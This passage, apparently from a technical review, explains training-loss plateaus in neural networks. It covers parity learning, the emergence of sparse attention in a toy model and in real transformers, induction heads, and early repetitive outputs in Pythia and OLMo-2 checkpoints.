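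So the plateau on sparse parities has the same cause as the plateau for single-index models with k of 3 or more. The proofs were still incomplete in 2022, because the convergence theorem for ordinary ReLU networks needed batches of about dᵏ examples and a special initialization. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) lists two later results. One proves that a two-layer network learns the case k = 2 with about d examples, and the other proves that dᵏ⁻¹ examples are enough for general k. Both match the statistical-query lower bounds up to logarithmic factors.

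Abbe and colleagues study the opposite extreme, the product of all d signs. There is only one such function, so the learner doesn't have to find which positions matter. Whether a two-layer ReLU network learns it still depends on the starting weights. Training succeeds in a number of steps polynomial in d if the weights start as random signs. If they start Gaussian, gradient descent on the correlation loss, with a little noise in the gradients, does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps.

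A short calculation shows why random signs help. If every weight is 1 or −1, then w·x is a sum of d signs, and the number of negative terms in it is (d − w·x)/2. The product of all the inputs is therefore

(−1) to the power (d − w·x)/2, times the product of the weights.

Each unit's projection already determines the label before training starts, so the network only has to learn to compute the label from it. Small Gaussian changes to the weights, with a standard deviation of order 1/d, don't remove this advantage. With a large enough constant standard deviation, the initial gradient's useful signal about the label is exponentially small in d. This flat start is far worse than a degenerate saddle with a fixed k, and larger batches don't overcome it in a practical amount of time.

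### Attention that starts out uniform

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their attention layers compute weighted averages over the tokens. The weights are often nearly uniform at the start of training and later concentrate on a few tokens. This shift can coincide with a sudden improvement in the network's performance.

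*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a small task. The input is a sequence of T tokens, each a Gaussian vector with d coordinates of variance 1/d. The label is W*x, where x is the last token and W* is a fixed matrix. The toy model takes a weighted average of all the tokens and multiplies it by a matrix W. It starts with equal attention, 1/T, on every token, and has to learn both W* and that only the last token matters.

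Under mild assumptions, the whole run depends on two numbers. One is w, the component of W along W*. The other is the attention score s of the last token relative to the others. While the attention on the last token is still small, it equals about eˢ/T, and the two numbers follow

dw/dt = eˢ/(T√d),  ds/dt = w eˢ/(T√d),  both starting at 0.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives s = w²/2, so w grows at speed exp(w²/2)/(T√d). It therefore runs away at a time of

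T√d · ∫ exp(−w²/2) dw = √(π/2) · T√d ≈ 1.25 T√d,

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity. For d = T = 256 this is about 5,100. The power law that Zucchet and colleagues fitted to simulations of the toy model, 1.51 T^0.99 d^0.49, gives about 5,500. Their own estimate comes from a linear approximation around the start. It also grows like T√d but has an additional logarithm, because the approximation leaves out how much the attention accelerates as s increases.

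Zucchet and colleagues conclude from the curvature at the start of training that the model begins near an unstable stationary point. Of the earlier cases, this point most resembles the saddle at zero weights, because the model's output depends on the product of w and the attention. Training starts close to such a saddle because 1/T is small.

Gradient descent pulls W towards W* from the first step, whatever W's direction, just as in a linear model, so it doesn't have to search for a direction. The factor √d comes from the small variance of the inputs. If the input coordinates had variance 1 and W* were smaller by a factor of √d, so that the labels stayed the same, the equations would give a plateau proportional to T alone.

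### How repetition shortens the plateau

In the toy model, if the relevant token appears B times in the sequence, it receives B times as much attention at the start, and the plateau becomes B times shorter. Both predictions held in simulations.

The other kind of repetition happens across sequences. With probability p, one special token takes the place of the relevant one. The plateau is then proportional to

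T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²).

At d = 256, this shortens the plateau by a factor of 1.8 if p = 0.1 and by a factor of 8 if p = 0.5. The special token gives the inputs one strong direction, which W learns first. This is enough to make the attention concentrate, which speeds up learning in all the other directions. As with power-law inputs, a strong direction speeds up the escape but slows the end of training because the remaining directions appear less often.

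Zucchet and colleagues repeated the test with actual transformers, in a version of the task where the relevant token's position changes from sequence to sequence and an extra input feature marks it. The plateau again followed power laws, but with different exponents.

| Model | Dependence on d | Dependence on T |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, very small steps | d^0.49 | T^0.99 |
| Two layers, four heads, Adam | d^1.29 | T^0.80 |
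| One layer, one head, Adam | d^1.31 | T^0.57 |
| One layer, one head, SGD | d^1.44 | T^1.07 |

Adam left the plateau up to nearly 100 times sooner than SGD on the harder versions of the task. Adding layers or heads (attention units that work in parallel) didn't shorten the plateau. Doubling the number of heads made it about 12% longer, although the learning rate wasn't tuned separately for each size.

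The dependence on sequence length fits the toy model reasonably well, at least under SGD. But the time grows with d much more steeply than √d, with an exponent of about 1.3 that neither the unit-variance argument nor a small starting overlap predicts. Zucchet and colleagues show that the architecture, the optimizer and details of the task all affect the exponents, but have no theory for the values.

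They also tested a task closer to what language models do. Each sequence lists pairs of tokens and then repeats the first token of one pair, and the model has to answer with the second. Transformers usually solve this with an induction head, a circuit of two attention layers. The first layer records at each token which token came before it, and the second uses these records to find the right pair. Both layers learned their attention patterns at the same time, in a single jump.

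The plateau's length grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25 and the number of possible tokens to the power 0.79, so doubling the number of pairs made it almost five times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the exponent for pairs is so high because two attention patterns have to form together. Repetition within the sequence shortened the plateau by up to a factor of 4, and repetition across sequences by up to a factor of 2. With too much repetition, the model learned shortcuts that fail on ordinary sequences, such as choosing the most frequent answer.

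### What a transformer learns during a plateau

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied the internals of small transformers while the loss was flat. In their main task, the input is 16 numbers, and the model must copy the first and then output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. They used a one-layer, single-head transformer with linear attention to rule out softmax as the cause of the plateau. Each training step used new examples.

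The model learned to copy the first number, which was the easy part, while its other answers were still poor. Within about 50 steps it also began to repeat itself, and about 80% of its output tokens matched the next token. The hidden vectors for different output positions became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Neither effect was present at the start, so training produced both.

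Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that falls on the positions the answer depends on. It rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over the run, with a noticeable rise between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely moved. Parities and phase retrieval show the same kind of hidden progress.

To test whether attention was the bottleneck, they changed it during training. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start made the model learn faster, and the similarity between hidden vectors peaked at about 0.6. Multiplying that attention by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau. In the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues, raising the starting attention shortens the plateau for the same reason that repeated tokens do.

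They also gave the model some of its final weights and retrained the rest. When it started with the final embeddings and attention weights, the rest of the network learned quickly and without a plateau. When it started with the final embeddings or the final weights of the later layers, but still had to learn attention, the plateau remained. In the toy model, by contrast, starting W at W* makes the attention score grow from the first step and shortens the plateau from 1.25T√d to about T. The comparison isn't exact, since W stands for several parts of a real transformer, but the result suggests that learning where to attend is slow for reasons the toy model only partly captures.

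Other tasks, including adding long numbers and computing running sums, also produced plateaus with partial solutions. When the task was to repeat the first input 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau. Repetitive outputs appear to be easy to learn, which may be why the model produces them first.

The early repetition resembles the committee machine's stall, in which all the hidden units learn the same feature. The committee machine's plateau follows from an exact symmetry between its units, but nobody has derived the transformer's plateau from a symmetry. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn. They also didn't measure how the plateau's length grows with the input dimension, so we can't tell from their experiments whether a small starting overlap contributes.

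### Early training of language models

Pythia and OLMo-2 are families of language models with published checkpoints from early in training. Gopalani and Hu gave 100 school science questions to Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and compared the hidden vectors of the first eight tokens of each answer. Before training, the average cosine similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65. Within a few training steps it rose above 0.9, and many answers were one token repeated, such as a line break.

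In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the similarity was 0.93 at step 150, the earliest available checkpoint, and fell to 0.43 by step 600. So this phase is short in large models.

These checkpoints show the same symptoms as the small transformers, but not necessarily the same stall. Gopalani and Hu measured the models' outputs and hidden vectors, but they don't report that the training loss stayed flat at those steps. A model that has learned only which tokens are common would also give nearly the same answer to every question. The cause of the early repetition in large language models is unknown, and there is no evidence yet that it comes from the small starting overlap that delays a single-index model.
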